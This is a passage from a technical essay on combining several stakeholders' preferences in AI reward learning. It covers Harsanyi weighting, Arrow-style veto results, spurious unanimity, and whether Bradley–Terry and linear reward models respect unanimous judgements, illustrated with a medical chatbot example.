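Giving up completeness doesn't mean giving up weights altogether. Danan and colleagues keep the rest of Harsanyi's framework, including independence and unanimity, and allow both the sources and the overall ranking to leave pairs unranked. When the sources do rank every pair, the result is that the overall ranking has a set W of permitted weightings. It places x at least as high as y exactly when every weighting in the set does:

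$$x \succeq y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_i w_i u_i(x) \ge \sum_i w_i u_i(y) \ \text{ for every } w \text{ in } W.$$

Suppose the chatbot's developer gives safety a weight of 0.2 but won't commit to exact weights for patients and doctors. Each may get anything from 0.3 to 0.5, and the two weights must add up to 0.8. Weighted sums change linearly across this range, so checking its two ends is enough.

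| | Patients 0.5, doctors 0.3, safety 0.2 | Patients 0.3, doctors 0.5, safety 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Reply 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reply 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reply 4 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Reply 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Reply 5, which passed the dominance filter because of its safety score, now ranks below all the others. Reply 3 ranks below Replies 2 and 4. Replies 1, 2 and 4 remain unranked against each other because each pair changes order within the range. This set of weightings ranks six of the ten pairs, while dominance ranks only one.

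A set containing a single weighting produces Harsanyi's complete ranking, while the set of all non-negative weightings produces the dominance rule, which Danan and colleagues identify as the extreme case. So a learner that relies only on dominance can meet every premise of Harsanyi's theorem except completeness. Between these extremes, a developer can rule out more options by narrowing the set, but has to justify its boundaries, which depend on the scales of the scores just as a single weighting does.

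Wang's proposal for detecting hard choices has almost the same structure. An agent would contain several reward models that differ in their weights. If all the models score one option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they conflict, the choice is hard. In the table, raising Reply 1's safety score by a point adds 0.2 to both of its totals, but it still scores above Reply 2 at one end of the range and below it at the other. The pair therefore passes the small-improvement test for incomparability. The range can also rank options that dominance can't, such as Replies 2 and 5. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual sketch and hasn't tested it.

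Sources can also have incomplete rankings of their own. Danan and colleagues allow for this because a person may be unable to rank some options, or may have a complete ranking that is only partly known. The second case usually applies in reward learning, because the learner sees only a sample of each person's comparisons. The overall ranking then combines weights with a choice among the utilities that fit each source, and the weights may depend on which utilities are chosen. In one of their examples, a source gets a weight of 1/4 under one possible utility and 3/4 under another, so it has no general weight that applies whichever utility is chosen.

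*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) explores an awkward consequence of keeping independence without completeness. Suppose only Replies 1, 3 and 4 are available. A coin flip between Replies 1 and 4 has expected scores of (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), so it dominates Reply 3, which scores (5, 5, 5). But neither Reply 1 nor Reply 4 dominates Reply 3. The learner would therefore prefer the coin flip to Reply 3, even though it prefers neither Reply 1 nor Reply 4 to Reply 3.

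Lederman finds it implausible to prefer one lottery to another when no outcome of the first is preferable to any outcome of the second, and proves that ruling this out conflicts with independence once enough options are incomparable. Lederman therefore weakens independence and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. A developer could instead compare only individual replies rather than lotteries, but this is difficult to maintain for a language model that samples its responses.

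### When sources disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that probabilities are objective or universally agreed (*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*). This is reasonable for the randomness in a language model's sampling, because anyone with access to the model can calculate the probabilities. It is less reasonable for the effects of a reply, since patients and doctors, for example, may disagree about whether a treatment will work as well as about how much they value its benefits.

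Danan and colleagues cite several results showing that Harsanyi's premises generally cannot all be satisfied when people differ in their beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and later Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what an agent must do instead to remain undominated. They consider principals, the people or organisations an agent acts for, who agree on its policy in advance and each judge policies by their own beliefs and utilities.

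With two principals, an undominated policy must have starting weights w₁ and w₂ and must choose at each step the action that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1] + w_2 P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2].$$

Here P₁(o) is the probability the first principal assigned in advance to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that principal expects from the action given those observations. The other terms are the same quantities for the second principal. In effect, the agent multiplies each principal's starting weight by how well that principal predicted the agent's observations.

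Suppose both principals start with a weight of 0.5, and the agent observes an event that one had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing each product by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities would move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

The calculation looks like Bayes' rule because, in the proof, the undominated policy is the best policy for an imaginary world where a hidden coin has decided, with chances w₁ and w₂, whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed. But the weights also measure how much the agent serves each principal's interests, so a principal who predicts accurately gains influence even over matters unrelated to the prediction.

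To see the effect on the replies, we can treat patients and doctors as the principals and again leave out safety. With equal weights and no observation, the chatbot gives Reply 2, which scores 6 with each group. Now suppose it will first learn whether some claim unrelated to the scores is true, and that patients give the claim a probability of 0.9 and doctors 0.3. If the claim is true, the patients' weight rises to 0.75, and Reply 1 wins with a weighted score of 7.25. If it is false, the doctors' weight rises to 0.875, and Reply 4 wins with 8.125. Patients expect this policy to give them 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, and doctors expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9. Both groups therefore prefer what is in effect a bet on the claim to the certain 6 from Reply 2.

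Critch and Russell's example shows that no fixed weights can reproduce such a bet. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. Whatever the colour, a robot with fixed weights gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice if it is above 2/3. Even at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot may use the colour to break a tie, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

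Under this result, the weights change with observations, but someone must still choose the starting weights. If the principals share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to each observation, so these probabilities cancel out and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. The arrangement works only if the losing side continues to accept it, as Critch and Russell acknowledge.

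### Spurious unanimity

If the fact has probability q, the bet gives patients an expected 2 + 7q and doctors 9 − 7q, for a total of 11. Reply 2 gives them a total of 12, so at least one group would do better with Reply 2 whatever the true probability. The two groups agree on the bet only because they assign the fact different probabilities.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no moral force. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* describes a well-known case in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident. Mongin's argument starts from the idea that an outside observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and it doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. The fact that everyone prefers an option is not such a reason, because a preference may reflect a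 passing taste or overlook important consequences. People's reasons for their preferences could justify the ranking, but if those reasons conflict, the observer has no common reason to adopt.

Annotators can agree spuriously without making an explicit bet. Suppose two annotators compare replies to a question about an election, and both prefer the reply that encourages people to vote. One supports the left and expects high turnout to help it, while the other supports the right and expects high turnout to help the right. The data shows a unanimous preference, but if both learned the true effect of turnout, one of them might prefer a different reply.

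A defender of the shifting-weights theorem can reply that its purpose is to make cooperation attractive. Critch and Russell worry that countries or companies unable to agree on a shared AI system will build competing ones, perhaps in a dangerous race. A policy that each side expects to benefit from is easier to agree to, even if one of them must be mistaken. Mongin's own distinction between what people prefer and what they decide gives this reply some support. A joint decision may be legitimate as an exercise of self-government, even when people's reasons for it differ. But this defence covers only principals who have agreed to a policy. Annotators who rate replies haven't agreed to bet on anything, so a developer can't appeal to their consent.

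Another answer is to apply the unanimity condition only where beliefs agree, or only to final outcomes, where nothing is left to predict. That removes bets but requires more information than comparisons usually provide, since a developer would have to ask annotators separately what they expect a reply to cause and how much they would value the result. Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can occur even under certainty, when people agree on an outcome for different reasons, so this restriction wouldn't fully satisfy him.

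Agreement on a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem either when rankings are incomplete. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a dual version of the unanimity condition conflicts with respecting individual tastes, even if everyone accepts the same set of possible probabilities.

Spurious unanimity is a more serious problem for a learner that relies on dominance than for one with fixed weights, because the dominance learner bases its rankings on agreement alone. The filter's only ranking among the five replies places Reply 2 above Reply 3. If patients prefer Reply 2 because they expect it to lead to fewer hospital visits, and doctors prefer it because they expect more, the scores alone don't justify discarding Reply 3.

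## The veto that a unanimity rule gives each stakeholder

Harsanyi's theorem takes utilities as input, but many reward learners have only rankings. For them, the central result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. A learner can avoid this impossibility by leaving some pairs unranked, but doing so gives every source a veto.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rules can combine several rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions, which in plain terms are:

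- The rule works for any rankings the sources might submit.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every source ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
- How the overall ranking orders x and y depends only on how the sources order x and y. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and is unrelated to the independence axiom of expected utility.
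- No source is a dictator, whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting ranks the chatbot's replies 4, 2, 3, 1, 5, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose one source ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it breaks the condition on irrelevant alternatives, which is why removing green in the colour example reversed the order of red and blue.

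Arrow allowed rules to use only rankings because he thought it meaningless to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. A developer who disagrees can avoid his theorem by adding up scores, but then has to justify how those scores are scaled.

### Rankings with gaps

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, let the overall ranking leave pairs unranked, as long as it stayed transitive. Weymark proved that some group of sources, called an oligarchy, then has two powers. If all its members prefer x to y, x ranks above y, whatever anyone else thinks. If two members have opposite preferences about a pair, the pair stays unranked. An oligarchy of one is a dictator, so ruling out dictators gives at least two sources a veto.

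If the rule also has to treat all sources alike, every source belongs to the oligarchy. Bossert and Suzumura (2006), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, give the exact form of Weymark's conclusion. The dominance rule is the only transitive rule that meets four conditions: it accepts any rankings, treats sources alike, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and ranks x above y whenever x dominates y and equal to y whenever every source is indifferent.

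A unanimity rule lets one objector out of a thousand block a ranking because letting even a large majority outvote the rest can make the group's preferences circular. Suppose any three sources out of four could outvote the fourth, and the four ranked four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of them prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A, which is Condorcet's circle again. The same construction works with a thousand sources and a thousand options, where 999 outvote one at every step.

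The vetoes also prevent a developer from guaranteeing a useful result. Two veto-holders with exactly opposite rankings leave every pair unranked, so a rule with two veto-holders can't guarantee that at least one pair will be ranked. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, proved that there must be a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem, if the overall ranking must always have a top option, ranked at least as high as every other, or a bottom one. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, give a simpler proof and note that a much weaker requirement, that the overall ranking always rank at least one pair, has the same effect even if every source also ranks at least one pair.

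Letting the sources leave gaps in their rankings, as when an annotator answers "can't say", doesn't help either. Eisermann (2018) proved in *Arrovian Juntas* that every rule of this kind for complete rankings extends in exactly one way to incomplete ones. Accepting such answers therefore neither adds nor removes rules.

### Calling every conflict a tie

A learner could keep completeness by treating every conflict as a tie. This is the Pareto extension rule, which the economist Amartya Sen studied. It ranks x above y if x dominates y, and ranks them equally if neither dominates the other.

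Patients prefer both Reply 2 and Reply 3 to Reply 4, while doctors prefer Reply 4 to both, so Sen's rule ranks Reply 4 equal to each of them. Replies 2 and 3 should then be equal to each other, but Reply 2 dominates Reply 3, so the rule ranks it higher. The ranking is therefore not transitive, and no set of reward numbers can reproduce it.

Transitivity fails only when ties are involved. If x ranks above y and y above z, then x still ranks above z. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, point out that both rules come about as close as possible to meeting Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Sen's rule gives up some transitivity, while the dominance rule gives up completeness. Duddy and Piggins think giving up completeness is easier to accept, since transitivity is the more compelling requirement. For a single choice, the two rules give the same result, because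 both discard only Reply 3.

Allowing ties to be intransitive doesn't remove the vetoes either. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed this as a way out of Arrow's problem, and Allan Gibbard responded around 1970 with a theorem that went unpublished for over forty years. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) shows that Arrow's remaining conditions still produce an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when unanimous and produces a tie when divided. Gibbard named it a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), he calls the system "vastly unsatisfactory". A small oligarchy can ignore everyone else, and a large one will rarely agree on anything.

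### Weaker vetoes

When there are more sources than options, a developer can let large majorities overrule small minorities by giving up full transitivity. Bossert and Suzumura replace it with a condition that forbids only cycles in which some option is strictly better than the next, and they require the rule to treat all options alike. Then x can outrank y if, among sources who prefer one to the other, the share who prefer y is less than one divided by the number of options. With 100 annotators and five replies, 81 could outvote 19, but 80 couldn't outvote 20. With three sources and five replies, as in the chatbot example, only the dominance rule is available.

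This partly answers the complaint that dominance treats a 99–1 split like an 80–20 split. But it loses a useful property of the dominance filter, which is that every discarded option has a surviving replacement that everyone likes at least as much. Suppose four annotators rank three options from best to worst. Two rank them A, B, C, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. If three annotators can outvote one, A ranks above B and B above C, while A and C stay unranked because the annotators split evenly. A learner that discards every outranked option keeps only A, even though half the annotators prefer C to A.

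The limit also depends on how many options the rule might have to compare. A language model can write far more replies than there are people, so a single rule for all those replies would have to be the dominance rule. A developer could apply a looser rule separately to each sample of five replies, but the combined rankings might then form a cycle.

Duddy and Piggins propose making the ranking a matter of degree. Under their proportional rule, if two of three people prefer x to y, the claim that x is better than y is true to degree 2/3. One objector can keep the degree below 1 but can't force it to 0, so the veto is weaker.

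Whether these graded preferences count as transitive depends on how degrees combine along a chain. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B and two-thirds prefer B to C, at least a third must hold both views and so prefer A to C. If each share is only half, possibly nobody holds both. Duddy and Piggins prove that weak vetoes are possible if the definition of transitivity lets two positive degrees combine to zero. Otherwise, full vetoes return. A developer would still have to decide what degree is high enough to discard an option, and any cut-off below Bossert and Suzumura's limit can produce circular preferences.

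### What the veto protects

A stakeholder can use the veto to block a ranking without removing either option from consideration. Patients can stop Reply 4 from ranking above Reply 1, but Reply 4 remains in the undominated set, so the tie-breaking rule may still pick it as the chatbot's reply.

Under the dominance filter, a source can always keep an option in the chosen set by ranking it alone at the top, even if every other source ranks it last. This is how the safety reviewers keep Reply 5 in the set. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) calls a voter with this power a "nominator".

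When interests are opposed, the filter does little more than prevent waste. Suppose two parties divide 10 units in whole numbers, and each cares only about its own share. There are 66 possible divisions if some units can go unused. The filter discards the 55 that leave units unused and keeps the other 11, including the two that give one party everything.

A unanimity rule discards a division of 4 units each when a division such as 5 each would give both parties more, but it keeps a division of 10 and 0. It also keeps the division of 5 each, but the tie-breaking rule doesn't have to choose it. A party that would have received 4 units could therefore end up with none, without the unanimity rule contradicting any unanimous ranking. A fair division has to come from the tie-breaking rule, or from rankings that already take fairness into account.

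Stakeholders may also misreport their rankings. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks a single winner and three or more options can win, then either someone can sometimes gain by lying or one voter is a dictator. The filter returns a set of options, so whether a voter gains by lying depends on when one set counts as better than another. Under a cautious standard proposed by Jerry Kelly, a voter prefers a new set only if every option in it is at least as good as every option in the old set, and at least one is better than some option in the old set. Brandt and colleagues report that, by this standard, nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking to the filter.

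Kelly's standard misses some lies that benefit the liar, however. If the chatbot picks at random from Replies 1, 2, 4 and 5, patients' expected score is (9 + 6 + 2 + 1)/4, or 4.5. If they falsely claim to prefer Reply 3 to Reply 2, Reply 3 joins the set, and their expected score rises to 23/5, or 4.6. This isn't a gain under Kelly's standard, because the new set still contains replies that patients like less than some in the old one. Adding a deterministic tie-breaking rule doesn't solve the problem, because the combined rule picks a single winner and is therefore subject to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

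The filter gives limited protection against manipulation, but it keeps many options. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) describes it and several other rules that resist manipulation as very indecisive. Much of this indecisiveness seems unavoidable. Brandt and colleagues consider rules that let voters declare ties and use only the number of voters who prefer each option to each other option. Any such rule that meets Kelly's standard and never chooses a dominated option must make every voter a nominator. They also cite a proof that no rule can meet a slightly stronger standard while treating voters alike and avoiding dominated options.

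### Who gets a veto

The requirement to treat sources alike does not determine who should be a source. If the chatbot's developer leaves out the patients, Reply 4 dominates Reply 1, which is the patients' favourite, as well as Replies 2 and 3. Only Replies 4 and 5 remain, and patients scored these two lowest. This breaks no condition in Weymark's theorem, because the theorem applies to whichever sources the developer chooses.

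A developer can also give some sources a lower rank. Eisermann classifies all the possible arrangements and describes one with three voters that would fit the chatbot. Doctors and safety reviewers would both hold vetoes. Doctors would decide alone if the safety reviewers were indifferent, while safety reviewers and patients would have to agree if the doctors were indifferent. Patients would have no influence on these five replies, because the doctors gave no two of them the same score.

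How people are grouped also affects who has a veto. The doctors' score of 9 for Reply 4 is a single number for a whole panel, so a doctor who disliked that reply has no veto over it. Treating each doctor as a separate source would restore the veto but leave more pairs unranked. To choose a grouping between these extremes, the developer has to decide which disagreements within a profession deserve protection, and the filter provides no criterion for deciding.

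A veto only helps if someone uses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their pooled judgements will almost certainly cause harm. The dominance rule is safer than a majority vote here, because one annotator who recognises the trope can prevent the worse reply from ranking higher. But if nobody on the panel recognises it, the filter may discard the better reply, and the data will show no dispute. Unanimity can also be spurious, as in Mongin's cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it.

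Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving some people a veto over a particular subject. If most users say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, the copyright holders could still have a right to refuse, however large the majority. They justify this veto by the respect owed to ownership claims, or by arguing that everyone would accept the policy on reflection. It is more limited than the veto in Weymark's theorem, which covers every pair of options. A developer would have to add it separately, for instance by removing infringing replies before the sources rank the rest.

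### Obeying only what society agrees on

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, propose a similar standard for society as a whole. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never makes a choice that contradicts a ranking society generally agrees on. These rankings form only a partial ordering, so many choices remain open. People agree to leave some of these choices to whoever operates the system, as they do when companies compete or design products. Others will be contentious whichever option is chosen, and Korinek and Balwit think governance should settle these conflicts. Rights are one method, because they protect certain things that people agree on and leave the rest open.

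Gibbard's objection to large oligarchies applies here too. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a standard for all of humanity might forbid very little. If each of the two parties in the division example cares only about its own share, an AI system can give its operator all 10 units without contradicting any ranking the two parties share.

Korinek and Balwit would partly address this by accepting near-universal agreement, so that a few dissenters couldn't block a general preference for saving lives. They don't set a threshold, and Bossert and Suzumura's result suggests that the choice needs care. If 99% of people can overrule 1%, the agreed rankings can form a cycle once there are 100 options. The proposal is therefore safer for a short list of broad principles than for a long list of detailed outcomes.

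A stronger reply is that the gaps accurately reflect questions society hasn't settled. A developer who uses weights to settle them is making a decision that belongs to someone else. People may also agree on more than their interests suggest. Each party in the division example may want all 10 units and still judge 5 and 5 to be fairer than 10 and 0. If both report that judgement, the filter discards the unequal split. How much a unanimity rule can decide therefore depends heavily on what the developer asks people to rank.

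Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a related distinction when they criticise preference aggregation. What people say they would enjoy can differ from what is good for them and from what they think right overall, as the copyright example shows, so combining one kind of answer may not serve the others. As part of their case for negotiated norms, they also object to maximising everyone's combined preferences as a goal for AI. Comparing preferences across people needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide. Maximising the combined preferences would run into the same computational problems as central economic planning. And the developers able to build such a system have incentives that conflict with making it impartial, so it would probably impose its creators' values.

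The best argument for aggregation is that a shared system must do something even when its stakeholders can't agree, and weights at least give a definite answer. Harsanyi argued for equal weights because someone with an equal chance of being any of the people affected would choose the option with the highest average utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that people are less likely to agree on a way to compare everyone's preferences than on a set of norms, so a small group would have to impose the weights.

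If negotiation over norms fails, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that stakeholders would hypothetically agree on. They also suggest that each party could run its own system where that system has little effect on outsiders. These suggestions are reasonable, but someone still has to judge what the stakeholders would agree on, and separate systems don't solve the problem when one party's system harms another party. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement in such cases could lead to exploitation or destructive conflict, and hope that the parties would at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

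## Whether standard reward models respect unanimous judgements

With a single reward number, no source has a veto, but a developer might at least expect the rewards to match any judgement that all the sources share. Whether they do depends on how freely the model can assign rewards and on which responses people compared.

### Rewards without restrictions

A Bradley–Terry fit meets the unanimity condition if the model can assign any reward to each response and every source has compared every pair. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove this in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose every source ranks x above y. Then x wins at least as often as y against every other response, and x beats y directly. If a fit gave y the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the recorded choices more probable, so that fit couldn't have been the best one.

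The guarantee can fail when comparisons are missing. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, people choose a over b 100 times, b over c once, and c over a once. The data shows no disagreement about any pair, but no ranking can match all three preferences. The best fit puts a about 4.7 above b, with c halfway between them, which reverses both single comparisons. That is probably the right response to so little evidence, but it means a developer can't tell from the raw data whether people are unanimous.

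### The linear social choice model

Real reward models compute a reward from a response's features, so they can't set each reward separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple version of this, which they call linear social choice. Each response x is a list of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x = \theta_1x_1 + \dots + \theta_dx_d.$$

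Each source i also has a vector v_i and prefers x to y when v_i · x is greater than v_i · y. Training looks for the θ with the lowest total penalty on the recorded comparisons.

A linear reward can produce only some rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order, but it can't put the middle one first.

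The model's linear reward is realistic when developers train only a reward model's final layer and keep the rest fixed, because the reward is then linear in the features that this layer receives. The assumption that the sources are linear in the same features is stronger. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, find it more plausible for written criteria such as helpfulness than for individual annotators. They appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their feature space.

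Ge and colleagues prove that a linear Bradley–Terry reward can rank y above x even though every source ranks x above y. This can happen even when every source has ranked every response, and the same holds for almost any convex penalty. Their example has six responses and two groups of people. One group's vector doesn't produce the ranking the proof needs, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected.

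### A unanimous judgement reversed

The example below follows Hollender and Kraiczy's construction, which requires only four responses, with numbers chosen to suit the medical chatbot. Patients supply two-thirds of the comparisons and doctors one-third, and the features are the two groups' scores. Draft A+ is a light edit of Draft A that both groups like slightly better. The last two columns give the Bradley–Terry rewards, with Draft A fixed at zero.

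| | Patients | Doctors | Linear reward | Unrestricted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft A+ | 1.2 | 9.2 | −0.01 | 1.14 |
| Draft B | 2 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| Draft C | 9 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.51 |

We can see how the linear fit goes wrong by starting without A+. From best to worst, patients rank the other drafts C, B, A and doctors rank them A, B, C, so every comparison splits two to one in the patients' favour. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.94 for C.

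The linear model has to produce these rewards from the scores. Patients score Draft B one point above A and Draft C eight points above it, but C's reward relative to A should be only twice B's, because the comparisons don't record how much better C is. The patients' scores alone can't produce that ratio. Adding the doctors' scores makes it possible, because doctors score B and C similar amounts below A, four and five points. The model fits the rewards with a weight of 0.052 on the patients' score and −0.104 on the doctors' score, so for a given patients' score, a higher doctors' score lowers a draft's reward.

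Adding A+ changes the weights only slightly, to 0.046 and −0.101. The edit adds 0.2 to each score, which raises the reward by 0.009 through the first weight and lowers it by 0.020 through the second. A+ therefore ranks below A, although everyone prefers A+.

A gap of 0.01 would hardly affect a trained policy, but the same weights can produce larger errors on new responses. Suppose the policy writes a draft that patients score 8 and doctors score 1. Both groups like it less than Draft C, but its reward is 0.26 higher. With β = 5, training would multiply the odds of the worse draft over Draft C by about 3.6.

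Such reversals don't always happen. If both groups had scored A+ more than about 0.6 points above A, the fit would have ranked the two correctly. A linear reward fitted to the chatbot's original five replies, with equal numbers of comparisons from all three sources, also places Reply 2 above Reply 3, by about 0.4.

### How disagreement uses up the budget

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of θ. If the sources agreed on everything, training could keep lowering the penalty by scaling up a θ that ranked every pair correctly. Disagreement prevents this. When the sources split two to one on a pair, the penalty is lowest at a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, and grows without limit as the gap moves away from that value in either direction. The disputed pairs therefore keep the rewards close to particular values.

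All the comparisons share this budget, and a comparison has more influence when its two responses are very different or when many other comparisons point in the same direction. Drafts A and A+ differ by only 0.2 on each score. Ranking them the wrong way round gives a penalty of 0.699, compared with 0.693 for giving them equal rewards. Correcting the error would mean changing the weights, which would raise the penalty on the five disputed pairs by more than it lowered the penalty on this one.

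A limit on the size of θ can cause the same failure with a single source. Hollender and Kraiczy's example has three responses with features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), where δ is small. If δ is 0.1 and the source's vector is (0.5, 1), the source values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so it prefers c to b. But if θ must have length 1, the best θ is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives c a reward of −0.09 and ranks it below b. This θ puts nearly all its weight on the first feature because two of the three comparisons involve a, and both depend almost entirely on that feature. Weight decay and other common training techniques that keep parameters small might therefore cause violations even without disagreement.

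### More flexible models and better data

If the model's rigidity causes the problem, a more flexible model should help. A linear reward with d features can assign any combination of rewards to up to d + 1 responses, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent. In that case it respects unanimity, as an unrestricted reward does. The draft example has two features, so the failure required a fourth response.

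Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimous judgements. For polynomial reward functions of degree k, they construct a violation with k(k + 1) + 2 responses, so the number grows from 4 for linear rewards to 8 for quadratic ones and 14 for cubic ones. They position the responses so that only one polynomial of the permitted degree achieves the best rewards, and that polynomial decreases as either feature increases. They then add a slightly better copy of one response, as with A+. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are bounded. Both constructions need only three sources, all of them linear.

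Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset whose comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in feature space evenly. A linear reward then satisfies a stronger condition, agreeing with every unanimous preference in the whole space, including those between responses that nobody compared. The proof uses the data's symmetry, which makes a source's total penalty depend only on the length of θ and on how closely θ aligns with that source's vector. If θ went against a direction that everyone liked, another θ of the same length would align more closely with every source's vector and so have a lower penalty for all of them.

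Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations return if directions are evenly spread but comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the penalty. Covering all directions is much harder, because language-model features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the responses a model writes probably vary along far fewer. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones in neglected directions, but they leave open how many new comparisons a developer would need.

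### Pairwise majority consistency

Pairwise majority consistency is a stricter requirement. If the majority preferences over all pairs form one ranking, without cycles, the reward must reproduce that ranking, provided the model can represent it.

Bradley–Terry fits can violate majority consistency even without restrictions on the rewards. In the colour example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, majorities rank blue first, then red, then green, but the fit puts red first. Noothigattu and colleagues see a trade-off here, because the fit reflects a strong preference for red over green but overrides a narrow majority for blue over red. In linear social choice, Ge and colleagues prove that the convex penalties that can violate unanimity can also violate majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy find that majority consistency can fail even with evenly spread data.

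It is less clear that a developer should want majority consistency. If a share p of the votes follows one vector and the rest follow another, majority consistency requires the reward to switch completely from one to the other as p passes 50%. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that many applications would do better with something between the two.

A developer can obtain majority consistency by replacing each pair's votes with the majority label before training, as many deployments already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this works, but also that any linear rule that uses only majority labels must sometimes violate unanimity. Their proof uses nine responses, each with four features. One special response has the features (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and each of the others has 1 or −1 in one feature and 0 in the rest. Majorities prefer the special response to every other, but any linear reward must rank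 some other response above it, because its reward is at most 80% of the highest one. Whichever response that is, five people could have produced the same majorities while all preferring the special response to it, and the majority labels don't show whether they did.

### A repair based on majority wins

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It uses each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it goes through the remaining responses from the highest Copeland score to the lowest and picks the first one that some linear reward could place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous judgement. Testing whether such a reward exists is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Ranking m responses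 requires solving on the order of m² linear programmes.

The rule ranks the four drafts C, B, A+, A. This corrects the order of A and A+, but it also matches the patients' ranking. The doctors supply a third of the comparisons but have no influence on the result. The rule also doesn't determine the sizes of the reward gaps, which affect how strongly the policy changes in training.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation on a corrected version of the six-response example, with 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair. The Copeland-based rule respected the unanimous pair in every run. This improved the ranking, but as the data grew, the top-ranked response gave the worst-off group the same utility under this rule as under Bradley–Terry.

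The rule is guaranteed to work only if each source's own ranking is linear in the features. If no linear reward ranks all the unanimous pairs correctly, the rule can't even fill the first position.

### A repair that adds slack

Nasipuri and colleagues avoid that assumption by letting the reward depart from the linear model. They give each response c its own correction, or slack, ε_c, so that its reward is θ · x_c + ε_c. They then look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the two conditions:

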